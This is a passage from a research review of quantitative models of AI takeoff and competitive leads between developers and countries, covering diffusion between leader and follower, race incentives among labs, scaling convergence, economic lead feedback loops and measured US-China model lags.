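All these results depend on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. Forethought's equation lets the two substitute for each other fairly easily, so more researchers always help, though each adds less than the one before. Its median estimate gives thinking and experiments equal weight.

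Other evidence suggests that thinking should get less weight. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if companies spend efficiently, each input's share of the budget shows how much it contributes. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If α is a third and Forethought's other medians stay the same, r falls from 1.2 to 0.8. Kwa's range for labour's share of research, 0.12 to 0.35, gives an r between 0.3 and 0.8. An identical rival falls further behind if α is above about 0.42 and catches up if it is below, so a modest disagreement about α is enough to reverse the prediction.

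Forethought defends its higher estimate partly with surveys. Five AI researchers who considered ASARA directly expected it to make total progress about five times faster, or software progress about ten times faster. When asked about each source of the speedup separately, they gave answers that implied 28 times. In interviews for AI 2027, researchers thought that having a tenth of the chips would slow them down by only 40%. These are opinions about conditions nobody has experienced. Forethought chose a lower median of eight times because less capable AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

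The surveys are evidence about how much automation speeds up a company at first, while r determines how its pace changes afterward. A company could speed up eightfold on the day it automates and still have r below 1.

The limit is stricter if thinking and experiments can't replace each other beyond a certain point. With enough automated researchers, progress would depend only on the number of experiments. With a fixed number of chips, the growth rate would fall as ideas got harder to find, and the gap would shrink whatever the other parameters were. The AI Futures Model avoids this limit because research taste makes each experiment more useful. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces chips at AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

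Chips may also limit how much a developer can gain from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past algorithmic progress worked best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(A, T) · T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms help until A equals T. After that, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more chips. The leader would stop there, and an identical rival would draw level L months after the leader stopped.

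However, companies may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they kept building larger clusters, and they might find other algorithms if the number of chips stopped growing. Forethought expects the software loop to last for several orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil and Barnett, whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubt that it would last for more than one. If they are right, this loop alone could not turn any lag into a software gap larger than tenfold.

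### How uncertain r is

Forethought derived its median for r by making a series of adjustments to one estimate from computer vision, a field that builds programs to recognise images, so the median is less precise than it looks.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision, compared with the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Count the value of more capable AI as well as cheaper AI | 2.8 |
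| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Remove the help from growing supplies of chips for experiments | 3 |
| Remove easy discoveries made possible by larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for ideas getting harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimate nearly triples and then falls by more than two-thirds. Most of the steps are judgements, and a small change in any of them could bring the result below 1. Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

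Cunningham and colleagues start from language models instead, but their result is just as sensitive to its assumptions. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return on research effort is exactly 1. They also list a newer estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. That would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration from 15% per point to about 7%. The 9% implied by Anthropic's engineers would then be enough. If the engineers were really only twice as fast, the gain would be 4 to 5% per point, which would be too small.

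These estimates have another problem when applied to one company's lead. The algorithmic progress figure covers the whole field, while the staff figure comes from the leading companies. Those companies also use ideas from universities, each other and other branches of AI, but the calculation attributes all of that progress to their own researchers. If outside research has grown more slowly than the companies' own, total effort has grown more slowly than the staff figures suggest, and the true r for the field is higher than estimated. But a high r for the field doesn't mean that one company could advance as quickly alone.

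If a company does a tenth of the research it benefits from, and automation multiplies its own research labour by 900, the total labour behind its progress rises only about 90-fold. At Forethought's median estimate, a tenfold smaller increase in the number of researchers halves the speedup, so the company would progress four times as fast as before instead of eight. The lead it gains before an identical rival automates would be roughly half as large.

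As the company's AI researchers come to outnumber everyone else's, the company depends less on outside ideas, and its rivals have more to gain from its discoveries. If enough of those discoveries reach its rivals, the company's lead may not grow even if r is above 1.

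## Gan's model of a leader and a follower that learns from it

The single-developer models have no equation for how a leader's discoveries reach its rivals. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, added one in a November 2026 paper and used it to study treaties between rival countries. The leader advances through research alone, while the follower also learns from the leader.

The leader's half of the model first appeared in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which modeled a single developer. That paper treated the rival as a deadline, under which no milestone could arrive more than 12 months late. The later paper replaces the deadline with a second developer.

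### The two equations

Write F for the leader's capability, on a scale that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. K is the leader's computing power and x is the share of it that goes into capability research. The leader's pace is

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε.

The first factor, φ(F), is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F. Gan makes it rise tenfold between the two milestones. The exponent ε is one half, so a developer needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. Compute doubles every six months and so quadruples every year, which by itself doubles the pace every year.

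At full speed, the leader puts half its compute into capability research and gets from the Automated Coder to TED-AI in 18 months. It takes 15 months to reach the middle of the scale and three more to cover the rest. By the end it is progressing 28 times as fast as at the start. Better models multiply its speed by ten, and having eight times as many chips multiplies it by a further 2.8.

Forethought had tried to estimate whether automated research would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Gan assumes it would, because φ rises with capability even if K never grows.

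The follower's capability is F_B, and its pace is

dF_B/dt = a · 2^(t/12) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − F_B),

where t is in months. The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a pace of a, doubles every year as compute grows, and rises with the quality of the follower's own models. The second term is diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fixed share δ of the gap by learning from the leader. The term drops to zero if the follower overtakes, since it then has nothing left to copy.

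A fixed share means that a follower learns most when it is furthest behind. Bostrom expected roughly the opposite for distant rivals. The equation also omits sudden thefts like the one in AI 2027, and followers that use the leader's models for research, as Chinese companies do in Anthropic's bad scenario. In Gan's model, the follower's research productivity depends only on its own models.

How much copying "a tenth of the gap each month" describes also depends on the scale used to measure the gap. Because φ rises by the same factor for each step in F, the scale here is in effect logarithmic, and diffusion closes a share of the logarithmic gap.

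### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Suppose the leader stops when it is ahead by G₀, and for simplicity let the follower's own research continue at a constant pace a. The gap G then shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

The solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt) − a/δ,

which reaches zero after

T = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a.

The quantity u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own work at the moment the leader stops. If u is 4, diffusion is contributing four times as much.

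Gan compares this catch-up time with the raw lead, the time the follower would take to cover the gap at its speed before the halt. If it had been keeping pace with the leader, that speed was a + δG₀, so the raw lead is G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing one by the other gives

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u)/u.

Without diffusion the ratio is 1. It rises with u, so the more the follower relies on copying, the longer the leader can stop.

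The formula can also be used to infer how much the follower depends on the leader from the lead and the catch-up time. Lifland and colleagues had estimated the American lead over China at four to eight months and the catch-up time at about a year. The table shows what those estimates imply, with the last column calculated from the same formula.

| Raw lead | Catch-up time as a multiple of the lead | u | Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Share of the gap closed per month |
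|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% | 24% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% | 13% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 7% |

In the middle row, the follower closes a little over four months of the six-month gap in the first half-year after the leader stops, and the rest in the next half-year.

These diffusion shares come from the ratio of two rough judgements, not from measurement, and they change a lot when either judgement changes. If the lead is six months but China would need only eight months to catch up, the share from diffusion falls from 80% to about 45%. The range in the table already covers both a China that mostly copies and one that does nearly half of the work itself.

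### How far a leader can slow down

A leader that slows without stopping keeps adding to the gap. If it moves at a constant speed ν, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = ν − a − δG,

and settles where the right-hand side is zero, at

G* = (ν − a)/δ.

If ν is at least as large as a, this resting gap isn't negative and the follower never overtakes the leader. If ν is smaller than a, the follower eventually passes the leader, unless the leader reaches the end of the scale first. The threshold is therefore the follower's own research speed. The speed of diffusion doesn't affect it, because copying can only bring the follower level with the leader.

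If the leader is six months ahead and the catch-up time is 12 months, the follower's own research supplies a fifth of its progress. The leader could slow to a fifth of its former speed and never lose first place, but it could not then stop for as long before the follower caught up. At half its former speed, the gap would settle at 2.2 months of progress at the old pace, and the leader could stop for only about seven months, compared with 12 before it slowed down.

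The same formula applies when the leader speeds up, the more important case in a takeoff. If automation makes both developers' own research ten times as fast while δ stays the same, ν and a both rise tenfold. The resting gap also rises tenfold, from six months of ordinary progress to 60, although the calendar lag is still six months. This kind of diffusion keeps the follower in the race, but the capability gap still grows with the pace of research.

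If δ also rose tenfold, the gap would stay at six months of ordinary progress. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether copying speeds up along with research. Distillation might speed up, since AI systems can do much of the work. Gan keeps δ constant, which is closer to Kokotajlo's view of leaks and spying.

In the full model, both developers accelerate, and the threshold for staying ahead becomes a share of the leader's compute. Gan finds that the leader must put at least 0.86% of its compute into capability research to be sure of staying ahead, compared with the 50% it would use at full speed. At just under 0.86%, the leader would take 47 months to reach TED-AI, and the follower would catch up just as the leader got there. At 0.5%, the follower would overtake the leader after about 20 months.

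Growing compute also makes a pause riskier the longer it lasts. If both developers stop and the follower later restarts in secret, it has more chips than when the pause began. It could catch the leader in 12 months if it restarted immediately, 8.6 months if it restarted after one year, and 5.7 months after two years, even though the gap between them stays the same during the pause.

A leader that is overtaken can still regain its lead, though. Gan considers a leader that waits for 36 months while the follower races from the first day. The follower passes it after a year, but then has nobody to copy and by month 36 has covered only about a fifth of the distance to TED-AI. The leader restarts with 64 times its original compute and reaches TED-AI less than four months later, well ahead of the follower. So the follower would have to use its temporary lead before the leader restarted, for example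 to attack or to demand concessions.

### The fitted values

To fit the full model, Gan chose a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. He also assumed that the follower starts out moving as fast as the leader did six months earlier. These conditions determine the two unknowns:

| Quantity | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed by diffusion each month (δ) | 10.6% |
| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | 81% |
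| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's at the same capability and date | 0.131 |

The share of the gap closed each month is lower than the 13% in the earlier table because the follower's own research now speeds up during the catch-up period, so it needs less copying to catch up in 12 months. Doubling the length of the takeoff to 36 months barely changes the fitted values, with 11.2% of the gap closed each month and 82% of initial progress coming from diffusion. These values depend mainly on the assumed lag and catch-up time.

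Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of what any country can do. Since research speed rises with the square root of compute, a speed of 0.131 corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. Parrack's estimate that the US has about nine times as much compute as China would instead give the follower 11% of the leader's compute and a third of its research speed.

The follower in the fitted model is therefore much weaker than China's chips suggest. Chinese developers may use their chips less well, or use a smaller share of them for research. But the 12-month catch-up time may also be too long. Gan tried stronger followers that start six months behind at the same speed but depend less on diffusion. One with 0.27 of the leader's research speed catches a halted leader in 9.1 months, and one with 0.42 does so in 7.6. A follower with a third of the leader's speed would take between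 7.6 and 9.1 months, so a leader that counted on a full year would lose its lead several months sooner than it expected.

In the most extreme case, the follower has as much compute as the leader and there is no diffusion. The follower is six months behind but catches a halted leader in 4.4 months, because it has more chips than the leader had when covering the same ground. A follower with half the leader's compute takes exactly six months, since the leader had that much compute half a year earlier. These cases are a better guide to rival American companies than the fitted one. A company behind an equally rich competitor has a shorter lag to make up and depends less on copying, so its competitor can't pause for long without being caught.

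The model also bears on the disagreement between Aschenbrenner, who wanted to protect secrets, and Anthropic, which put more weight on chips. Better security reduces diffusion (δ), and chip controls reduce the follower's own research speed. In the simple version with constant speeds, a small percentage cut in the follower's own research speed lengthens the catch-up time in proportion to the raw lead. The same percentage cut in diffusion lengthens it in proportion to the catch-up time minus the raw lead.

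With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, security and chip controls are equally valuable, and a 10% cut in either diffusion or the follower's own speed gains about 0.6 months. Security is worth twice as much as chip controls with a four-month lead, and half as much with an eight-month lead. Lifland and colleagues' range of four to eight months is therefore too wide to show which policy is more valuable. The gains are modest. In the full model, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

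### When the follower arrives

In a race, neither developer stops. Running both equations forward from the fitted values gives the dates below, counted in months from when the leader builds its Automated Coder. The leader stays at TED-AI after month 18, and the follower keeps learning from it.

| Capability | Leader | Follower | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (0) | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 months |
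| 0.5 | 15.1 | 20.0 | 4.9 months |
| 0.75 | 17.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 months |
| TED-AI (1) | 18.0 | 27.5 | 9.5 months |

The follower gains slightly on the leader at first and then loses ground. When the leader reaches TED-AI, the capability gap has grown from 0.06 to 0.64. The follower is then at about 0.36, a level the leader passed a little under five months earlier, which is a shorter calendar lag than at the start. The follower needs nine and a half months to go from 0.36 to 1, about twice as long as the leader took.

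An identical rival with a six-month lag would have finished at month 24. The fitted follower finishes later because it copies the leader's results but has less research capacity. Diffusion is strongest just after the leader finishes, when the gap is widest, and then fades. By about month 23, half of the follower's progress comes from its own research, which is slow.

Still, diffusion greatly speeds up the follower. With the same research capacity but nothing to copy, it would not reach TED-AI until month 49. If it could copy freely until the leader reached TED-AI and then was cut off, it would arrive at month 36. Even securing itself that late would therefore double the leader's time as the only developer with TED-AI, from nine and a half months to about 18. By contrast, a follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion would arrive less than two months after it.

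Nine and a half months is long by the standards of AI 2027, where OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. It fits the AI Futures Project's warning that a winner could have the only superintelligences "for some months", although the model stops at TED-AI, before superintelligence. A leader that kept improving would give the follower more to copy but would also be further ahead. The result also depends on the assumed 18-month takeoff. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months. Its forecasters also give a 10% chance that the period lasts longer than an upper figure, which ranges from 3.6 to 15.5 years depending on the forecaster.

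### Three identical labs

A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), drops the difference between leader and follower. It models three labs with the same compute and technology. The labs start level and keep their findings private. Each follows the leader's equation above and chooses how much of its compute to put into capability research.

In the model, a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three labs. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, because it considers the threat to its own prospects and ignores the threat to the other two labs.

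When they race, the three labs put 50% of their compute into research and reach TED-AI together after 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, each would use 0.06% and they would take 69 months. The 18 months is an input, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose 50%. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, the labs would use 0.72% of their compute under the common rule and, by the same equation, take about 48 months.

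The labs are identical and make the same choice, so none can take the lead. The model therefore explains how fast close rivals go, but not why they are close. If one lab alone adopts the 0.06% share, Gan finds that the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. They would then finish after about 20 months, four years before the cautious lab. This gap comes entirely from a choice about safety, and it is much larger than the gap between American companies in any of the scenarios. In practice, the cautious lab would learn from the others, as the follower does in the two-country model, and would not fall nearly so far behind.

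Gan also considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. All three labs then share the same frontier. No lab can get ahead by doing more research, so they no longer compete for the prize. Each lab's research also moves everyone closer to danger, so each has reason to count all of the risk it adds. The labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone enforcing it.

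This is the formal version of Plan A's argument for publication, and it holds only if labs publish all their findings immediately. A lab that publishes two months late has a two-month head start, and a lab that keeps some research private also has an advantage. Either one restores part of the contest. The model's payoffs also leave out revenue from customers, which gives real companies another reason to want better models soon.

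The three-lab model leaves out that published findings would also reach foreign developers. In the two-country model, this would raise δ. So publication that kept the American labs level with one another would also reduce how long they could slow down before a foreign follower caught up.

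## Models of knowledge transfer, scaling limits and economic lead

In Gan's model, knowledge passes only from the leader to the follower. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, lets discoveries pass between developers in every direction. In his model, developers can accelerate together even though none could alone, and the gap between them can shrink as they do. Two other groups of researchers ask whether rivals with less money can keep up, one by studying diminishing returns to computing power and the other by studying national income.

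### How gains multiply within and between developers

Burtsev begins with a single developer whose AI gets slightly better at research. If nothing got in the way, each unit of improvement would raise the developer's research productivity by a. Only a share χ of that gain survives testing, training and deployment and helps with the next round of research. Meanwhile, each unit of improvement makes further progress harder by σ. The reproduction number is

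R = χa / σ.

As in an epidemic, the threshold for R is 1. Each small gain leads to a larger one if R is above 1, and the gains fade if it is below. Whether software progress accelerates depends in a similar way on whether r is above 1. If a is 3 and σ is 2, R is 0.75 when half of the gain survives and 1.2 when 80% does, so a developer could cross the threshold just by getting better at testing and using what its AI produces.

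In the simplest version, more chips or staff make progress faster but don't change R, because they use up the easy ideas as quickly as they strengthen the feedback. The development cycle also limits how fast a lead can grow, because a developer can multiply a small advantage by at most R per cycle, however many chips it has. If R is 1.5, the advantage can grow at most 2.25 times a year with a six-month cycle and almost four times with a cycle of 0.3 years.

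For several developers, Burtsev replaces R with a matrix. Each entry is the gain one developer gets from an improvement at another developer (or at itself), divided by how quickly research is getting harder for the developer that gains. Here is an example with two developers, A and B.

| | From an improvement at A | From an improvement at B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gain to B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

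Each developer's own reproduction number is 0.8, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone. Suppose A makes a discovery worth 10 units on top of the progress both were already making. A's gain in each later cycle is 0.8 times its own gain in the previous cycle plus 0.4 times B's, and B's gain follows the same rule.

| Cycle | A | B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
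| 1 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 8.96 | 8.32 | 17.28 | 0.64 |

A's 10 units would have shrunk to about 5 by the third cycle without the other developer. The two developers' combined total instead grows by 20% per cycle, because each unit of improvement produces 0.8 units at the developer that made it and 0.4 at the other. The sum, 1.2, is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which Burtsev uses as the reproduction number of the whole network.

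The gap between the developers is multiplied each cycle by the matrix's other eigenvalue, 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so it shrinks by 60% per cycle. For two developers like these, the gap grows only if a developer's own reproduction number exceeds what it gets from its rival by more than 1. Evidence that AI research as a whole is accelerating therefore doesn't show that any developer's lead is growing.

With one-way transfer, by contrast, the follower keeps advancing only because it copies, and it still doesn't catch up. Suppose the leader's own number is 1.1 and it learns nothing from the follower, while the follower's own number is 0.5 and it gets 0.4 from the leader. The follower's gains settle at two-thirds of the leader's. Both developers' gains then grow by 10% per cycle, and so does the gap between them.

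### Burtsev's scenarios give no gap

Burtsev simulated three networks. He arbitrarily placed AGI halfway between today's capability and the limit of current research methods, and superintelligence 80% of the way to that limit. He also set the pace so that AGI would arrive after 24 years if there were no feedback, in line with expert surveys. The simulated arrival times are therefore useful only for comparing the networks.

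| Network | Research effort | Delay before gains return | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, weak transfer | Normal | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 16.53 |
| Open ecosystem, strong transfer | 20% below normal | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 12.58 |
| Global competition, uneven transfer | 20% above normal | 1 year | 8.97 | 13.42 |

Global competition produces AGI first because the blocs put in more effort. The open ecosystem moves fastest from AGI to superintelligence, taking 2.8 years compared with 4.5 under global competition and 6.1 for closed laboratories. It does this with a third less effort than the competing blocs, and none of its members is above the threshold on its own.

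These times are for the first developer to arrive. Burtsev doesn't quantify how far behind the others are, saying only that the closed laboratories gradually diverge. In that scenario, the leader's own reproduction number starts at exactly 1 and the others' start below 1.

His single-developer simulations show how large the gap could become if developers shared nothing. A developer with an a of 6 reaches the two milestones after 8.40 and 11.08 years, while one with an a of 3 reaches them after 12.90 and 24.73 years. The lag between them therefore grows from 4.5 years to almost 14. An identical rival's lag would stay the same, so the whole increase comes from one developer using AI better for research. A twofold difference in a may be unrealistically large, but nobody has measured a, χ or σ for any company.

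### Why small budgets might be enough

Burtsev's weaker developers depend on other people's discoveries. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that they could also catch up because extra computing power eventually buys very little. Their measure is loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It falls with effective compute, C, according to

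loss = A · C^(−0.155) + L₀,

where A is a constant and L₀ is a minimum that no amount of training can reduce.

Gundlach and colleagues compared a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a frontier developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold each year. Cheaper chips multiply both developers' effective compute by 1.4 a year, and better algorithms multiply it by another 2.8. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows almost fourfold a year, while the frontier developer's grows 14-fold.

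At those rates, the avoidable part of the loss falls by 19% a year for the small developer and by 34% for the frontier developer. The gap between them peaks after a little over three years, at 24% of the avoidable loss each started with. It then narrows because the frontier developer has less avoidable loss left to remove. By year ten the gap is 10%, although the frontier developer is by then spending over 300,000 times as much as the small developer.

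However, the small developer's calendar lag grows by about half a year every year, because it takes almost two years to make the progress that the frontier developer makes in one. The gap also grows indefinitely when measured in doublings of effective compute, the usual measure of progress in takeoff modelling.

### The same models converge on one measure and diverge on another

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out which measures of capability converge between developers, as loss does. Any score with a maximum converges, including every test marked out of 100%. A score with no maximum converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute. If two developers' effective compute after t years is aᵗ and bᵗ times the starting amount, the logarithms grow in proportion to t log a and t log b, which move apart. Taking logarithms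 again turns their ratio into a constant difference, log(log b / log a), so the gap in a score that grows like log log C neither grows nor closes.

Their main example is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They used METR's earlier estimate that the frontier horizon doubles every seven months, and calculated that a developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed. The next table applies their formulas to two developers that both start at GPT-4's level.

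| Years since they were level | Frontier horizon | Small developer's horizon | Success on a one-hour task, frontier | Success on a one-hour task, small developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hour | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 6 | 120 hours | 5 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | Over 99.9% | 97% |

By year ten, only the frontier model would be able to take on a year's work, though a customer with one-hour tasks would barely notice the difference.

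Which measure matters depends on the use. A cheap phone can now beat any human at chess, so extra computing power no longer helps someone who only wants to beat people, but it still helps against another chess program. AI research probably involves both kinds of use. Replacing a company's coders is a fixed standard, so a small developer would eventually meet it. Research beyond that point has no obvious maximum, and neither does outwitting a rival's AI in a conflict. Fogelson and colleagues add that where the best competitor takes everything, even a tiny lead can win the whole prize.

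A developer with a fixed budget also represents the rivals in most takeoff forecasts poorly, because their budgets grow too. At Fogelson and colleagues' growth rates, a rival that always had a tenth of the leader's computing power would stay about eleven months behind. Its test scores would converge with the leader's, but its time horizon would remain a fixed fraction of the leader's.

### If the best algorithms stay secret

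All of this assumes that everyone gets the better algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues accept that a company might keep its methods to itself, and that small developers would then catch up much more slowly. They argue that scores with a maximum would still converge in the long run as long as some progress remained shared. Their theorem implies that cheaper chips alone would be enough for scores to converge.

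The gap in loss could remain large for decades, though. If the frontier developer in Gundlach and colleagues' example keeps all its algorithmic progress secret, the small developer's effective compute grows only 1.4-fold a year. The gap then peaks after almost six years instead of three, at 65% of the avoidable loss instead of 24%, and doesn't fall back to 24% until about year 27.

A takeoff would make secrecy more important because the leader's own AI would make most of the discoveries, though neither paper models this. A takeoff of a year or two would also fall entirely within the period when the gap is still growing, so eventual convergence would do little to help rivals.

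Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether their result applies to models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data. Loss has a limit because a fixed body of human writing contains only so much to learn. A model that practises on new problems can keep learning. Companies now rely heavily on this kind of training, so the result is weakest for the systems most likely to automate research.

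### When a national lead becomes permanent

Two countries could have equally good AI and still have very unequal economies. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models a leading and a following bloc and asks when the gap between their incomes would keep growing without limit. The model tracks three gaps: the quality of the blocs' AI (x), how widely they use it (z), and the hardware available to run it (h). Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so a gap of zero means the blocs are equal on that measure.

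With the leader's temporary head start left out, the equations are

dx/dt = λₓx + β · min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z − (a penalty when z exceeds h)

dh/dt = μy + λₕh,

where y is the income gap. A negative λ means that a gap closes by itself through imitation and investment. The strength of learning from use is β, ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use, and μ measures how much extra income goes into hardware. Sytsma finds three feedback loops that can make a lead permanent.

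| Loop | How it works | The gap grows if |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up AI research | λₓ > 0 |
| Flywheel | Use produces data that improves AI, and better AI gets more use | βρ > λₓλ_z |
| Hardware moat | Income buys hardware, which allows more use and more learning | βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ) |

The flywheel condition applies when hardware is plentiful, and the hardware-moat condition applies when it is scarce. Sytsma states the hardware-moat condition for economies where investment responds quickly to income. In his "stable gap" example, every λ is −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the gap would grow, because βρ (0.08) exceeds λₓλ_z (0.0225). With scarce hardware it slowly closes, because βμ (0.01) is below the threshold of 0.015. A chip shortage can therefore keep the leader from pulling further ahead, unless the leader reinvests enough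 of its income to escape the shortage.

His flywheel example is much less stable. Every λ is −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. Each gap would shrink by about a fifth in a year if left alone, but with unlimited hardware the logarithmic gaps would double every year. A 10% lead in both quality and use would then become a fivefold lead in each within about four years.

### What the 4,000 runs show

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, and each run covered 20 years. The leader's head start ranged from 3 to 24 months. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. At that point, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

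| Head start | Runs in which the gap closes | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes the final gap larger but hardly affects whether it closes. In the equations, doubling every initial advantage doubles the logarithmic gaps at every later date, but it can't turn a shrinking gap into a growing one. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, a gap that grew forever in his model might instead settle at a very large size.

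The high share of runs with growing gaps also depends heavily on the range he chose for λₓ, −0.30 to 0.50. He drew values uniformly from this range, so about 62% of runs contain an intelligence explosion before anything else happens. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 were in this group. Another 80 reached it through the hardware moat and two through the flywheel. Leads that begin with the flywheel usually run into a hardware shortage as use spreads, and then depend on reinvestment.

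Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.50 from Forethought's work on automated research. He assumed that automation would make software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the leader's speedup would survive imitation. The result estimates how much the gap widens each year, but he uses it as the rate per unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, his equation makes the lead grow faster than the estimate supports.

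The lower limit of −0.30 may understate how fast followers imitate. At that value, the follower closes about a quarter of a technology gap in a year, while Gan's fitted follower closes a tenth each month. More than four-fifths of Sytsma's runs without an intelligence explosion meet the flywheel condition, but fewer than half would if imitation were as fast as Gan's estimate.

In a post also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma put the median time to a 100-fold income gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. That is slower than AI 2027, partly because a λₓ of 0.50 makes the logarithmic gap in quality grow by only 65% a year. He also argued there that DeepSeek's R1 narrowed the gap in capability but not necessarily the gaps in use and hardware. A country could therefore keep building models as good as its rival's and still fall behind economically.

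Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong version of "full-stack denial", which restricts the leader's chip supply and slows its research, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of runs without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of runs with one. Acting earlier raised the second figure to about a quarter. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented a 100-fold gap in 19% of runs without an intelligence explosion and under 1% of runs with one. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's chip supply only if it controlled something the leader couldn't replace, such as a step in chip production.

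## Measured gaps between developers in 2025 and 2026

Sytsma's simulations cover head starts of 3 to 24 months. Benchmark comparisons from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to nine months behind the best American ones, depending on the test and on how the tester converts scores into months. The gaps between the leading American companies seem smaller, but fewer people have measured them.

Most of these comparisons are between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which companies sell only as a service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the lag between the two types is a fair estimate of China's lag. The estimate is too high if a Chinese company has a closed model better than the best open-weight one, or sells a model for a while before publishing its weights.

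### From scores to months

The simplest way to measure the gap is to match dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open-weight model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. A month later Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

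Matching dates tends to make lags look short because frontier scores rise in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 on 1 January and its successor scores 120 on 1 May. Matching dates puts a rival that scores 101 on 1 June one month behind, although it barely beats a five-month-old model. A straight line between the two closed models' scores puts the rival almost five months behind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses trend lines. It treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

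chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI estimates models' abilities from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a scale on which 200 more points triple a model's odds of solving a task. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. CAISI put the Chinese lag at about eight months because DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

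A third method starts from growth rates. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, and their horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag was

5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months.

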